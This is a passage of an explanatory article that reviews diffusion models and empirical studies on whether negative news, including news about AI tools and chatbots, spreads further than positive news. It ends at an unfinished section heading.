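Suppose a lawyer with a = 20% and b = 30% has one contact in favour of an AI tool, with a weight of 20%. The lawyer has a 20% chance of forming any opinion, and it would be positive 70% of the time, which gives a 14% chance of ending up in favour and 6% against. If a second contact, with a weight of 30%, comes out against the tool at the same time, the chance of forming an opinion rises to 50%, and that opinion would be positive 40% of the time. The chance of ending up against the tool rises to 30%, but the chance of ending up in favour also rises, to 20%, because the criticism makes the lawyer more likely to form an opinion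 at all. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a warning can never increase the chance of ending up in favour.

The formula treats good and bad influence the same way, so any negativity bias has to come from people whose own leanings are more negative than positive. The earlier rule is a special case of this formula. On a chain, each person hears from only one contact, so s is either 100% or 0%. If a is 0% and b is 10%, people who form an opinion after hearing from a positive contact are positive 90% of the time, and those who hear from a negative contact are never positive, as in the earlier rule when q is 0.9.

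Raising a above zero gives people some chance of liking a tool despite a warning. The table shows the chance of a positive view along a chain, with b at 10% and a first person who is positive 90% of the time:

| Distance from the start | a = 0% (warnings always work) | a = 5% | a = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 66% | 68% | 70% |
| 6 | 48% | 55% | 60% |
| 20 | 11% | 36% | 50% |

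The columns differ little at distance 3 and a lot at distance 20, so it makes little difference which rule is right for messages that pass through two or three people. In the long run the chance settles at a/(a + b), so opinion turns entirely negative only if nobody who hears a warning ever likes the tool anyway.

### Bad news that people share more

Neither model makes people more willing to share bad news than good news. *Misinformation due to asymmetric information sharing* (Buechel, Klößner and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that can. Each person starts with one piece of evidence for or against a claim. In every round, people pass a fraction of all the evidence they hold to their contacts and add what they receive to their own. The fraction can differ between positive and negative evidence.

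Suppose everyone has ten contacts and passes on 10% of positive evidence but 11% of negative evidence. Each round multiplies the total positive evidence by 2 (1 + 10 × 0.10) and the total negative evidence by 2.1 (1 + 10 × 0.11). If 80% of the evidence is positive at the start, negative evidence overtakes it in round 29, makes up 82% of the total by round 60, and eventually makes up nearly all of the total. Any gap between the two rates has this effect, but a smaller gap takes longer, and until then people's evidence can be fairly accurate.

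The number of contacts matters as much as the fraction shared. If people shared bad news with only eight of their ten contacts, they would have to pass on more than 12.5% of it for it to prevail. Buechel and colleagues also found that, for a given number of links, a small, dense group is much better at keeping a type of evidence circulating than a large, sparse one.

Such a small difference can decide the outcome only because people in the model count a message again each time it returns to them, and because no new evidence arrives after the start. In reality, a reader who recognised a crash story the third time they saw it would not count it as a third crash, and new reports of both kinds would keep diluting the old ones. The model is more useful for showing how repetition could magnify a gap in sharing than for predicting how far opinion would move.

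### Two thresholds on one network

If people pay more attention to bad news, they might also act on it after seeing fewer others do so. Watts's model can represent this with a lower threshold for dropping an AI tool than for taking one up.

If everyone has the same threshold φ, the vulnerable people in Watts's condition are those with at most K contacts, where K is the largest whole number not above 1/φ. In a simple random network, in which any two people are equally likely to know each other, the number of contacts per person follows a Poisson distribution. The share of people with k contacts is then e^(−z) z^k / k!, where z is the average. Multiplying this by k(k − 1) cancels two factors of k! and leaves z² times the Poisson share for k − 2. Adding up the terms from k = 2 to K turns the condition into:

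z × P(a Poisson number with average z is at most K − 2) > 1

Watts gives an equivalent formula, which the table applies to a network where people have four relevant contacts on average. The thresholds are invented.

| Threshold | K | Left side of the condition | Can one person start a large cascade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.9 | Yes |
| 15% | 6 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 20% | 5 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 25% | 4 | 0.95 | No |
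| 30% | 3 | 0.37 | No |

If people drop an AI tool once 15% of their contacts have dropped it, but adopt one only once 30% of their contacts have, then one person can set off a mass retreat from the tool, but no single person can set off mass adoption. Changing the average number of contacts wouldn't make mass adoption possible, because each new adopter would win over at most 0.84 other people on average, and adoption needs more than 1 to keep spreading.

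Where the two thresholds fall matters more than the size of the bias. If the threshold is 20% for retreat and 21% for adoption, the two are on opposite sides of the limit, so a large cascade of retreat is possible but one of adoption is not. With thresholds of 5% and 10%, people need to see twice the share of their contacts adopt as retreat before they do the same, but large cascades are possible in both directions. With 30% and 60%, large cascades are impossible in either direction. The limit also depends on the network. If people had ten relevant contacts on average instead of four, the left side for a threshold of 15% would fall to 0.29, and a single person could no longer start the retreat.

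The condition applies when one person, or a very small group, acts first. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* that large cascades can occur at any threshold if enough people start them. News coverage could prompt that many people to act at once. If a report of a serious AI incident led 15% of a tool's users to drop it on the same day, many of the remaining users would have several contacts who had left, and the condition would no longer apply. A bad story could therefore set off a larger reaction than a good one because more people saw it, even if the two thresholds were equal.

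### Support that doesn't come back

Watts's model treats retreat and adoption as separate processes, and nobody who has acted can go back. In *Decision-Making under Negativity Bias*, Doniec, Sznajd-Weron and Vazquez (2025) let people switch sides repeatedly. They adapted the q-voter model, in which a person consults q randomly chosen people (q here is not product quality) and changes sides only if all of them hold the opposite opinion. In their version, q depends on the direction of the change. With a negativity bias, a supporter of an AI tool might turn against it after consulting six opponents, while an opponent would have to consult eight supporters to switch back.

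People also change sides spontaneously, whatever others think. When it is someone's turn to reconsider, they switch spontaneously with probability p and otherwise consult a group. Let c be the share of people who are positive, m the number of supporters needed to win someone over, and n the number of opponents needed to turn someone away. The share then changes at this rate:

dc/dt = (1 − p) × [(1 − c) c^m − c (1 − c)^n] + p (1 − 2c)

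The first term in the square brackets is the chance that the person is negative and meets m supporters. The second is the chance that the person is positive and meets n opponents. The last part of the equation covers spontaneous switching, which pushes the population towards an even split.

Doniec and colleagues plotted the case where it takes six people to turn someone positive and eight to turn someone negative, which favours the positive side. Swapping the two opinions leaves the mathematics unchanged, so their results also describe a negativity bias with m = 8 and n = 6. Suppose nearly everyone in such a population starts out positive, and spontaneous switching becomes more common and then returns to its old level. Solving the equation gives these shares:

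| Chance of spontaneous switching | Share of people who are positive |
|---|---|
| 3% | 96% |
| 5.5% | 86% |
| 6% | 9% |
| 3% again | 4% |

Raising the level of spontaneous switching slightly above 5.5% destroys a large majority. Lowering it again doesn't bring the majority back, an effect called hysteresis. In this case no level of spontaneous switching does, so Doniec and colleagues call the hysteresis loop irreversible.

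The collapse starts because fewer opponents return to support, rather than because opponents persuade many supporters. When 4% of people are negative, eight randomly chosen people are all positive 72% of the time, so the few who become opponents soon return. When 15% are negative, that falls to 27%, though a supporter's chance of meeting six opponents in a row is still only about one in 90,000. Spontaneous switching then creates opponents faster than groups of supporters can win them back. Only later are there enough opponents to persuade people themselves.

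The change is also "irreversible" only in the sense that changing p can't restore the positive majority. Something else might. Once spontaneous switching has returned to 3%, the population would return to a large positive majority if an outside event raised the positive share from 4% to above about 64%. That is a huge increase, but it could happen if, for example, a company replaced a disgraced product with one that people judged afresh.

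The model also has a second, reversible loop while most people are negative. When p is between about 8.05% and 8.17%, the positive share can settle at either of two levels, depending on where it started. At 8.1%, these levels are about 21% and 37%. The share jumps to the higher level if p rises above this range and drops back if p falls below it. A loop this narrow would be very hard to detect in real opinion data. Negativity bias probably doesn't cause it, since the ordinary model with groups of six in both directions also has a reversible loop. The irreversible loop does seem to come from the asymmetry, and it appears with groups as small as two and three.

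A stronger bias can remove the irreversible hysteresis loop. Doniec and colleagues open their paper with a shopper who reads many good reviews of some headphones, then cancels the purchase after reading one bad review. The closest match in their basic model is n = 1, where a single opponent is enough to turn someone negative. That version has no sudden collapse and no hysteresis, because a positive majority can't last. With m = 2, n = 1 and spontaneous switching at 10%, about 11% of people end up positive even if everyone starts positive. A temporary shock can do lasting damage only if the bias is weak enough for a good reputation to survive until the shock.

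A preference for the positive side can also cancel the bias. If one opponent is enough to turn a supporter negative but six supporters are needed to turn an opponent positive, the negative side has a 32-to-1 advantage in an evenly split population. This is because one randomly chosen person is negative half the time, while six are all positive only one time in 64. Doniec and colleagues show that the even split can persist if supporters who meet an opponent are only 1/32 as likely to switch as opponents who meet six supporters. Even then, the split becomes unstable and one side takes over when spontaneous switching is rare enough.

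Another way of adding bias to the q-voter model removes the influence of the past. In *Persistence probability based dynamics and phase diagrams in biased q-voter models* (2026), the researchers choose a bias between 0 and 1. When it is below one half, everyone ends up negative regardless of how many people started out positive, unless the population began unanimous. But hysteresis can occur even when all groups are the same size. Doniec and colleagues point to a version of the q-voter model with a fixed group size and spontaneous switching that favours one opinion, which also has an irreversible hysteresis loop. They conclude that any asymmetry between the two opinions can make the outcome depend on the past, however researchers introduce it. Under their own rule, people consult strangers drawn from the whole population. Groups of friends who mostly talk to each other might keep a positive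 view alive long after it had disappeared elsewhere.

### Negative links are not negative messages

Research on signed networks addresses a different question, because "negative" there describes a relationship rather than a message. Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structural balance in complex networks* that a positive link stands for a relationship such as friendship or trust, and a negative link for enmity or distrust. A trusted friend who passes on terrible news about a chatbot therefore still has a positive link to the person who hears it.

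Hostile links between people usually make cascades smaller. *Threshold cascade dynamics on signed random networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) changes Watts's model so that people act only if enough of their friends have acted and none of their enemies has. If Ann's threshold is 20% and two of her five friends have stopped using an AI tool, she stops too, unless someone she distrusts has already stopped. In simulations with 100,000 people, cascades shrank as the researchers added more hostile links. They chose the strongest possible rule, in which one enemy can outweigh any number of friends.

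This result doesn't mean that bad news spreads less than good news, because distrust would obstruct a retreat from AI in the same way as a rush to adopt it. For instance, political hostility might limit a boycott of an AI company if people refused to join because their opponents had joined first.

In Huang and colleagues' model, "asymmetric" refers to the difference between adopting something and persuading others to adopt it. Once enough of an adopter's contacts have also adopted, the adopter starts persuading the rest. This makes large cascades easier to start, but good and bad messages follow the same rules.

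### What the researchers assumed

In every model described here that has a negativity bias, the researchers assumed the bias. Chen and colleagues assumed that warnings always work, and Doniec and colleagues assumed that turning people away takes a smaller group than winning them back. They then derived the consequences, such as the decline along a chain or the majority that doesn't return. Those derivations are sound, and some of the results are hard to guess from the assumptions. But the results can't be evidence that people have the bias, because the same models would produce a positivity bias if the positive and negative labels were swapped.

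Chen and colleagues cite psychological research to support their rule but leave testing it on real data to future work. They also wanted a rule under which each extra free sample adds less than the one before, because a simple algorithm is then guaranteed to achieve at least about 63% of the best possible result. They found that more elaborate versions of the model could lose this property. Yang and colleagues also designed their model to keep it.

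*The NPV of bad news* gives negative word of mouth twice the impact of positive, based on studies of negativity bias and on business students' opinions. East, Uncles and colleagues question this evidence in *Improving Agent-Based Models of Diffusion*. They argue that the studies measured attitudes and thoughts rather than purchases, and that asking students what would influence people mostly reveals what students believe about influence. Later research found that positive word of mouth changed people's intention to buy more than negative word of mouth did.

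The amount of each kind of message matters too. East and colleagues cite American data from 2009 in which 65% of conversations about brands were mostly positive and 8% mostly negative. Even if each negative conversation counted double, the positive ones would outweigh them by about four to one. The balance may be very different in conversations about AI, but bad news that counts double still outweighs good news only if there is more than half as much of it.

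## Does bad news in general travel further than good news?

Modellers can assume that bad messages carry more weight, but psychologists have looked for this negativity bias in people's behaviour. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that infants pay more attention to negative things than to positive ones, that adults do so quickly and automatically, and that people give negative information more weight when they make decisions. The usual explanation is that the bias evolved because failing to notice a predator is more dangerous for an animal than missing a meal.

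In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, Rozin and Royzman (2001) separated several effects that are often all called negativity bias. Potency is the tendency to feel a bad event more strongly than an equally large good one, such as losing £50 compared with finding £50. Dominance is the tendency for a mixture of good and bad to seem worse than the sum of its parts. For example, a diner might rate a good soup at +5 and a stray hair at −5, but rate the soup with the hair in it at −4 instead of 0.

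These effects concern what people notice, remember and feel, which may differ from what they share. Someone might read every word about a plane crash without sharing the story. David Stillwell, a social scientist at Cambridge, says in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why social media users like sharing negative news* (2024) that people might hold back bad news to avoid seeming like "a downer" to those they know. Stillwell and his co-authors found that people share it anyway, at least when they post links to news articles.

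### Links and headlines

*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) covers 95,282 articles that the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post published from 2019 to 2021. The researchers counted the Facebook and Twitter (now X) posts that linked to each article, about 579 million in all. They classed an article as negative if the average score of its emotional words, taken from a standard list, was below zero. After adjusting for date, length and writing style, they found that negative articles got 98% more Facebook posts and 34% more tweets than positive ones.

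A gap of that size can change the mix of news people see. Negative articles made up between 29% and 42% of each site's output. If 35% of a site's articles are negative, and each gets 98% more Facebook posts than a positive one, negative articles make up 52% of the site's links on Facebook. With the Twitter figure, they make up 42%.

The advantage was much smaller once an article was already on Twitter. Tweets that linked to negative articles got only 2% more retweets than tweets that linked to positive ones, and this is the more relevant figure for a cascade. However, negative articles got 61% more tweets and retweets combined, well above what the 34% and 2% advantages would produce together. A few very popular tweets about negative articles might explain the difference. The researchers analysed logarithms of the counts, so a rare tweet with thousands of retweets has little influence on the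 2% figure but can make up most of its article's total.

News organisations' own posts show a smaller effect. In an analysis of 140,358 tweets from 44 news organisations, which Watson and colleagues build on, more negative wording predicted more likes and retweets, while positive wording made no reliable difference. According to the published coefficients, a tweet got about 5% more engagement when the share of negative wording in its text was 10 percentage points higher. Nearly all the tweets date from the first four months of 2020, when the main news was the COVID-19 pandemic.

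Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that each extra negative word in a news outlet's post was associated with 5% to 8% more shares, except for conservative outlets on Facebook, where it was associated with about 2% fewer. Watson and colleagues found nearly the opposite on Facebook, where negative articles had a larger advantage if they came from right-leaning papers (122%) than from left-leaning ones (70%). The results could both be right, because the first study counted reposts of what outlets had posted and the second counted links that anyone had posted. But the conflict makes it risky to apply a figure from one kind of sharing to another.

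The largest of these studies found a small effect. In *News source bias and sentiment on social media*, Knutson, Hsu and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly 30 million tweets by 182 US news outlets from 2011 to 2020. They separated negative posts with high arousal, meaning strong emotions such as anger or anxiety, from calmer ones. They then ranked each post by its number of reposts, compared with the same outlet's other posts that year. Posts with high-arousal negative content ranked 3.27 percentiles higher than posts without it.

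For an outlet that published 1,000 posts in a year, 3.27 percentiles would be about 33 places. This is not the same as 3.27% more reposts, although the paper's discussion describes similar figures as percentages, because moving from the 50th to the 53rd percentile might take one extra repost or fifty. Calmer negative content raised a post's rank by only 0.7 percentiles, and positive content lowered it by 1.3 to 1.6.

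Readers would see more bad news than good from these outlets even if people shared both at the same rate, because about 47% of the posts contained negative language and only 26% contained positive language.

None of these studies can show whether bad news gets more shares because readers are more likely to pass it on or because more people read it. Robertson and colleagues studied reading, using 22,743 experiments by Upworthy, a website known for its clickbait. Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded which ones they clicked. After filtering, 12,448 experiments remained, with about 205 million headline views.

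In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise clicks from 139 to about 142 per 10,000 views.

Because readers were randomly assigned different headlines for the same story, differences between readers or events can't explain the results. But editors wrote whole headlines rather than swapping single words, so other differences between the headlines could still affect the results. The experiments also test negative wording rather than bad news. For a story about the end of California's ban on same-sex marriage, one headline said the ruling had made millions of people happy, while another predicted that people would be embarrassed the ban had ever existed. The second headline is negative, even though Upworthy plainly regarded the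 news as good.

Watson and colleagues had no data on readership, so differences in clicks could explain some of the gap they found in sharing. Wording alone probably explains little of it, because a few extra clicks per 10,000 views is a small effect compared with 98% more Facebook posts. However, articles about bad events might still attract many more readers because of the events themselves.

### Studies in which good news did better

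Berger and Milkman (2012), in *What makes online content viral?*, studied nearly 7,000 New York Times articles from three months of 2008 and recorded which ones made the newspaper's most e-mailed list. Positive articles were more likely to make the list, even after the researchers controlled for how prominently the website featured them and how surprising, interesting or useful they were.

Sharing depended on how arousing an emotion was, as well as on whether it was positive or negative. Articles that inspired awe, anger or anxiety were shared more, while sad articles were shared less. Sorting articles into good and bad news therefore groups infuriating stories with sad ones, even though anger and sadness had opposite effects. If one newspaper's bad news is mostly about scandals and another's is mostly obituaries, researchers could find that negativity increases sharing at the first and reduces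 it at the second, even if their readers are alike.

*Quantifying the Effect of Sentiment on Information Diffusion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) is often cited for the finding that bad news spreads faster but good news spreads further. Ferrara and Yang analysed 19.8 million English tweets from September 2014. Positive tweets got up to 2.5 times as many retweets as negative or neutral ones, but took almost twice as long as negative ones to get their first retweet. Neutral tweets were about as quick as negative ones, so the difference in speed could equally mean that positive tweets are slow.

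Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about news. The researchers left out every tweet with a link, photo or video, which excludes most of the ways people share news articles. They also calculated average retweets only among tweets that had at least one, although 79% of the tweets had none. If 30 out of 100 negative tweets got 10 retweets each, and 10 out of 100 positive tweets got 25 each, the positive tweets would average 2.5 times as many retweets by this method. But the negative tweets would have more retweets in total (300 to 250) and be three times as likely to get any.

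In *Does Bad News Spread Faster?*, Fang and Ben-Miled (2017) concluded that it does, based on 38 tweets about Britain's vote to leave the European Union. They divided retweets by the sum of retweets and likes, and this ratio was higher on five of six days for tweets by people who opposed the result. But a tweet with 4 retweets and 6 likes has a higher ratio than one with 3,000 retweets and 7,000 likes, so the ratio is a poor measure of how far a tweet spread.

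In *Good Friends, Bad News*, Hansen, Arvidsson and colleagues (2011) tried to explain why Berger and Milkman's results conflicted with Galtung and Ruge's theory that negativity helps an event become news. They suggested that people send cheerful things to friends but prefer bad news when addressing the public. To test this, they compared about 208,000 tweets about the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit with about 349,000 random tweets, and trained software to estimate how much each tweet resembled news.

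Negative tweets about the summit were more likely to be retweeted. In the random English tweets, negativity made no difference overall, but it did more to increase retweeting when a tweet resembled news. The researchers advised being pleasant to friends or giving the public bad news.

Their evidence is weaker than the slogan. The software labelled 84% of test sentences correctly, but labelling every sentence "not news" would have been right about 90% of the time, because only about 10% of the sentences in its source were news. The extra benefit of negativity for news-like tweets was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at tweets with emotional words. Their explanation fits the contrast between e-mailed articles and public tweets, but this test gives it only modest support.

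### Why false news isn't the same as bad news

False news isn't always bad news. A false report of a miracle cure, for example, is positive. Research on misinformation therefore doesn't by itself show that bad news spreads faster, although people often cite it as evidence.

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied about 126,000 fact-checked stories that some 3 million people tweeted between 2006 and 2017. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and they spread faster and further. The top 1% of false retweet cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000.

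Replies to false stories expressed more fear, disgust and surprise, while replies to true ones expressed more joy and trust but also more sadness, so the emotions didn't divide neatly into negative and positive. In their explanation, the researchers emphasised novelty, because false stories differed more from what people had recently seen.

A sharing advantage for false news can look like one for bad news if false stories are more often negative. In this invented example, false stories get 70% more shares than true ones, and valence makes no difference:

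| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| True stories | 60 stories, 10 shares each | 40 stories, 10 shares each |
| False stories | 20 stories, 17 shares each | 80 stories, 17 shares each |
| Average shares per story | 11.8 | 14.7 |

Bad news averages 25% more shares here only because more of it is false. A researcher who compared good and bad stories without checking their accuracy would wrongly conclude that people prefer to share bad news.

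Evidence is mixed on whether negative false news spreads further than positive false news. Innovate LI's *They're positive* reports on simulations of about 350,000 Twitter users who spread claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. The simulations suggested that these users favoured tweets with more negative emotion. But *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) cites research in which false rumours spread more widely when they contained more positive words.

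The claim that false news spreads in a different pattern also needs qualifying. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the data that Vosoughi and colleagues had used. When they compared true and false cascades of the same size, nearly all the differences in depth and breadth disappeared, which suggests that false cascades had been deeper and broader mainly because they were larger.

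A simple branching model shows how this can happen. If each post of a true story leads to 0.5 retweets on average, and each retweet does the same, the story gets an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 posts, including the original. If a false story has a 70% higher rate, each post leads to 0.85 retweets and the average total is 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 posts. The average cascade is therefore more than three times as large, and larger cascades can contain longer chains.

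If the number of retweets per post follows a Poisson distribution, the average has no effect on the shape of cascades of a given size. A true story with 200 retweets would be just as likely to form a long chain as a false story with 200. This model predicts Juul and Ugander's result if people are more willing to share false news but otherwise spread it in the same way. Their method could detect other differences in how things spread. When they compared videos, pictures, news and petitions, differences in shape remained after they matched the cascades for size.

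Similarly, if researchers found that bad news stories formed deeper cascades, a slightly higher chance of sharing at each step could be enough to explain it, without any special mechanism.

### Stories that get worse in the retelling

A retweet copies a message exactly, but people who retell a story in conversation choose what to keep. Psychologists study this with transmission chains, in which one person reads a message and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third.

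Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017), in *The sky is falling*, passed a story along 92 chains of four people. The story contained clearly positive, clearly negative and ambiguous events. People were more likely to pass on the negative events than the positive ones, and they tended to retell the ambiguous events more negatively.

Small differences in what people remember and pass on add up as a story is retold. Suppose a story has ten good points and ten bad ones, and each person who retells it keeps 70% of the good points and 80% of the bad ones. After four retellings, an average of 2.4 good points and 4.1 bad ones remain, so the story is 63% negative. After eight, it would be 74% negative, though only about 6% of the good points and 17% of the bad ones would be left.

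Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, had people pass messages along chains. The first person in each chain read balanced information about either nuclear power, which many people dread, or food additives, which most people fear less. Messages contained more negative statements the further they travelled, especially when they were about nuclear power. Showing the original balanced information to some people later in the chains didn't remove this bias, but knowing more about the subject did reduce it.

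In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people in chains of ten discuss triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose benefits and harms are disputed. The messages became shorter and less accurate as they moved along each chain, and different chains ended up with different messages. People adjusted the message to fit what they already believed, which influenced the next person, so opinions of the risk were passed on better than the facts. This makes a message more alarming when people are already worried, but it could make it more reassuring when they aren't.

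Participants in these experiments had to pass something on, so the experiments measured how a message changes rather than how far it travels. The results are more relevant to conversations, and to posts in which people describe a story in their own words, than to shared links.

### When bad news has the advantage

Bad news has the clearest advantage over good news when people share political news with a wide audience in language that provokes anger or fear. The advantage can shrink or reverse with a different audience, subject or emotion.

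*Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures* (2023) reviews research in which people with weak ties, such as acquaintances, were more likely to share negative content, while people with close ties were more likely to share positive content. Weak ties carry news into new social circles, so this pattern could help bad news travel far.

Negative language can help political tweets spread even when people are celebrating. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* (Schöne, Parkinson and Goldenberg, 2021) analysed 278,188 tweets with hashtags that celebrated Donald Trump's election in 2016. Tweets with more negative language got more retweets, while positive language made no significant difference. The result was the same among conservatives alone, so opponents using the hashtags don't explain it.

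The effect was tiny, though. The researchers scored retweets on a scale where a tweet with no retweets gets 0 and a tweet with one gets 0.5. Each extra point on a 0-to-4 negativity scale raised that score by 0.0018, which is equivalent to about 4 more tweets in every 1,000 getting a first retweet.

Hostility towards opponents may matter as much as negativity. Watson and colleagues found that negativity increased sharing more when an article was mainly about politicians from the other side. For sport, where readers also take sides, negative articles got more shares in some of the study's datasets and fewer in others.

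Negative messages don't always spread further in politics either. Pivecka, Ratzinger and Florack (2022), in *Emotions and virality*, had people read more than 3,000 tweets by five Austrian party leaders and judge which emotion each was meant to cause. Tweets meant to cause negative emotions were less likely to get retweets, while tweets meant to cause strong emotions, whether positive or negative, were more likely to. Dolan (2024), in *What spreads more efficiently on Twitter*, reports that in four Spanish elections, praise for a user's own party spread more efficiently than attacks on rivals. A party leader's followers are mostly supporters, who may enjoy passing on good news about their side.

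People also differ in their appetite for bad news. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months. Unlike most data on sharing, theirs include the stories each user saw but didn't open. Some users chose negative stories more consistently than others, and the app's personalised feeds reflected those preferences. The study measured what people read rather than what they shared.

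An average can hide such differences. Suppose a fifth of readers choose a bad story over a good one 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses at random. Overall, readers would choose the bad story 56% of the time, which looks like a mild preference shared by the whole public but comes entirely from a minority.

The effect of negativity also varies by community. In *Who gets blamed?*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 97,090 comment chains on the Chinese platform Weibo that followed posts about women's choices on marriage and children. Chains under negative posts were about 4% longer than those under neutral posts. Where most participants came from China's richer eastern regions, this difference almost vanished, and chains under positive posts were longer than those under neutral ones.

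That study used "negative" in an unusual sense, for posts that insulted or stereotyped people, such as unmarried women. A post that defended their freedom to choose counted as positive even if it was angry. The results therefore show how long people argue under hostile posts, not how widely they share bad news.

Platforms can add to the advantage by deciding what people see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

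## Is bad news about AI shared more than good news about AI?

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of how readily people share good and bad news about AI. Most researchers have counted how much of each people publish. A few have measured views or engagement, but without comparing good news with bad. Their results range from mostly negative to mostly positive, largely because they collected different material.

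### What journalists publish

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) examined 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The researchers used the other 4,000 for comparison. Those articles came up in the same search for "AI" but were mainly about something else, such as Air India, which has the same initials.

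Two language models generated a one-sentence moral for each story, as if it were a fable, and picked out keywords. "Risk", "greed" and "exploitation" were more typical of North American stories, and "progress", "prosperity" and "cooperation" of stories from the other regions. A North American article about AI was 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than one from elsewhere.

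However, North American outlets are more negative in general, and their AI articles were less negative than their other articles. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33.1% of these outlets' AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of the rest. In the other regions, the figures were 13% to 15% for AI articles and 15% to 25% for the rest.

When the researchers adjusted for whether each article was negative, the gap in cautionary morals fell from 15.1 points to 5.0. This adjustment may remove too much, because a warning about AI can itself make an article negative. The comparison with other articles is better evidence that the negativity isn't specific to AI, although articles that turn up in a search for "AI" aren't a random sample of the news.

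Tone also varied by industry. North American stories about AI in politics, law, media and entertainment tended to be more negative, while those about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were more positive. If a newspaper moved its AI reporter from the business desk to the politics desk, its AI coverage could become more negative without any change in how well AI works.

More recent coverage may be more positive. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* describes research by Carma, a company that sells media analysis, on 37 markets in 2025. Media in the Americas, Asia and the Middle East leaned towards stories about how AI would transform things, while European media were more cautious. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Piper and Pearman's results,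 because Carma's "Americas" includes Brazil, which Carma ranks among the most pro-AI markets.

Both studies measure supply, meaning how much good and bad news outlets publish, rather than how readily readers share it.

### What people post

Complaints about AI are common on Reddit. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examined 668,063 posts made between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 Reddit forums about chatbots and the companies behind them. The study used a language model to classify each post's attitude to the chatbot it mentioned, and found that 38% of posts were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. Each post counts once however many people read it, so these figures measure how much people post, not how widely their posts spread.

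Within this average, sentiment toward OpenAI and Anthropic moved in opposite directions. Between late 2022 and late 2025, the negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% to 46%, mostly replacing neutral posts. For Anthropic, the positive share rose from roughly 20% in late 2023 to 35% in late 2025, and the negative share fell from 49% to 27%.

The overall share of negative posts therefore depends on the mix of companies. At the late-2025 rates, a sample with nine OpenAI posts for every Anthropic post would be 44% negative, while an equal mix would be about 37% negative. In the study, 68% of the posts came from forums about OpenAI, so the average mostly reflects how people felt about OpenAI.

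Attitudes also shifted when companies released new models. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the positive share of posts about DeepSeek fell by 8.1 percentage points and the negative share rose by 16.0. People praised the engineering but complained about censorship, access and reliability. After Anthropic's releases, on average, the positive share rose by 3.0 points and the negative share fell by 4.4.

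A negative post doesn't always come from someone who dislikes AI. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT, some users protested that they had lost a friend. Software would correctly label these posts negative, but their writers were upset because they liked using a chatbot so much.

Other researchers have found a very different balance. *Global Sentiment Toward Health AI at the Dawn of the ChatGPT Era* (Wass, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers posts about AI and health on X (formerly Twitter), and *Exploring Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Libraries* (Li, Mandaloju and Chen, 2025) covers posts about AI and libraries on the same platform. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) covers tweets from the two months after ChatGPT's launch, and the University of South Carolina's *Social media weighs in AI* counts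 posts about AI in general.

| Study | Posts | Positive | Negative | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahimzadeh and colleagues | Chatbot forums on Reddit, 2022–2025 | 20% | 38% | Supply |
| Li and colleagues | AI and libraries on X, 2022–2024 | 19% | 45% | Supply and sharing mixed |
| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | ChatGPT on Twitter, 2022–2023 | 31% | 18% | Supply |
| University of South Carolina | AI on several platforms, 2024 | 63% | 37% | Supply and sharing mixed |
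| Wass and colleagues | AI and health on X, 2023 | 65% | At most 35% | Supply |

Some of the differences come from the subject. Posts about AI in health might come from doctors with a promising new tool or companies with something to sell, while posts in a chatbot forum might come from users who have just hit a usage limit. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,195 posts on the technology site Hacker News that linked to AI software projects. Most were neutral, but positive posts outnumbered negative ones, which is unsurprising because some of the people posting were promoting their own work.

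People also discuss different topics on different platforms. According to *Cross-platform social dynamics*, Instagram users who discussed ChatGPT talked a lot about image generators, Facebook users talked most about education, and creative writing was a major topic on Reddit. If people worry more about cheating in schools than about AI-generated poems, posts on Facebook could look more hostile to AI than posts on Reddit even if users of both platforms had the same opinions.

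### One bad month

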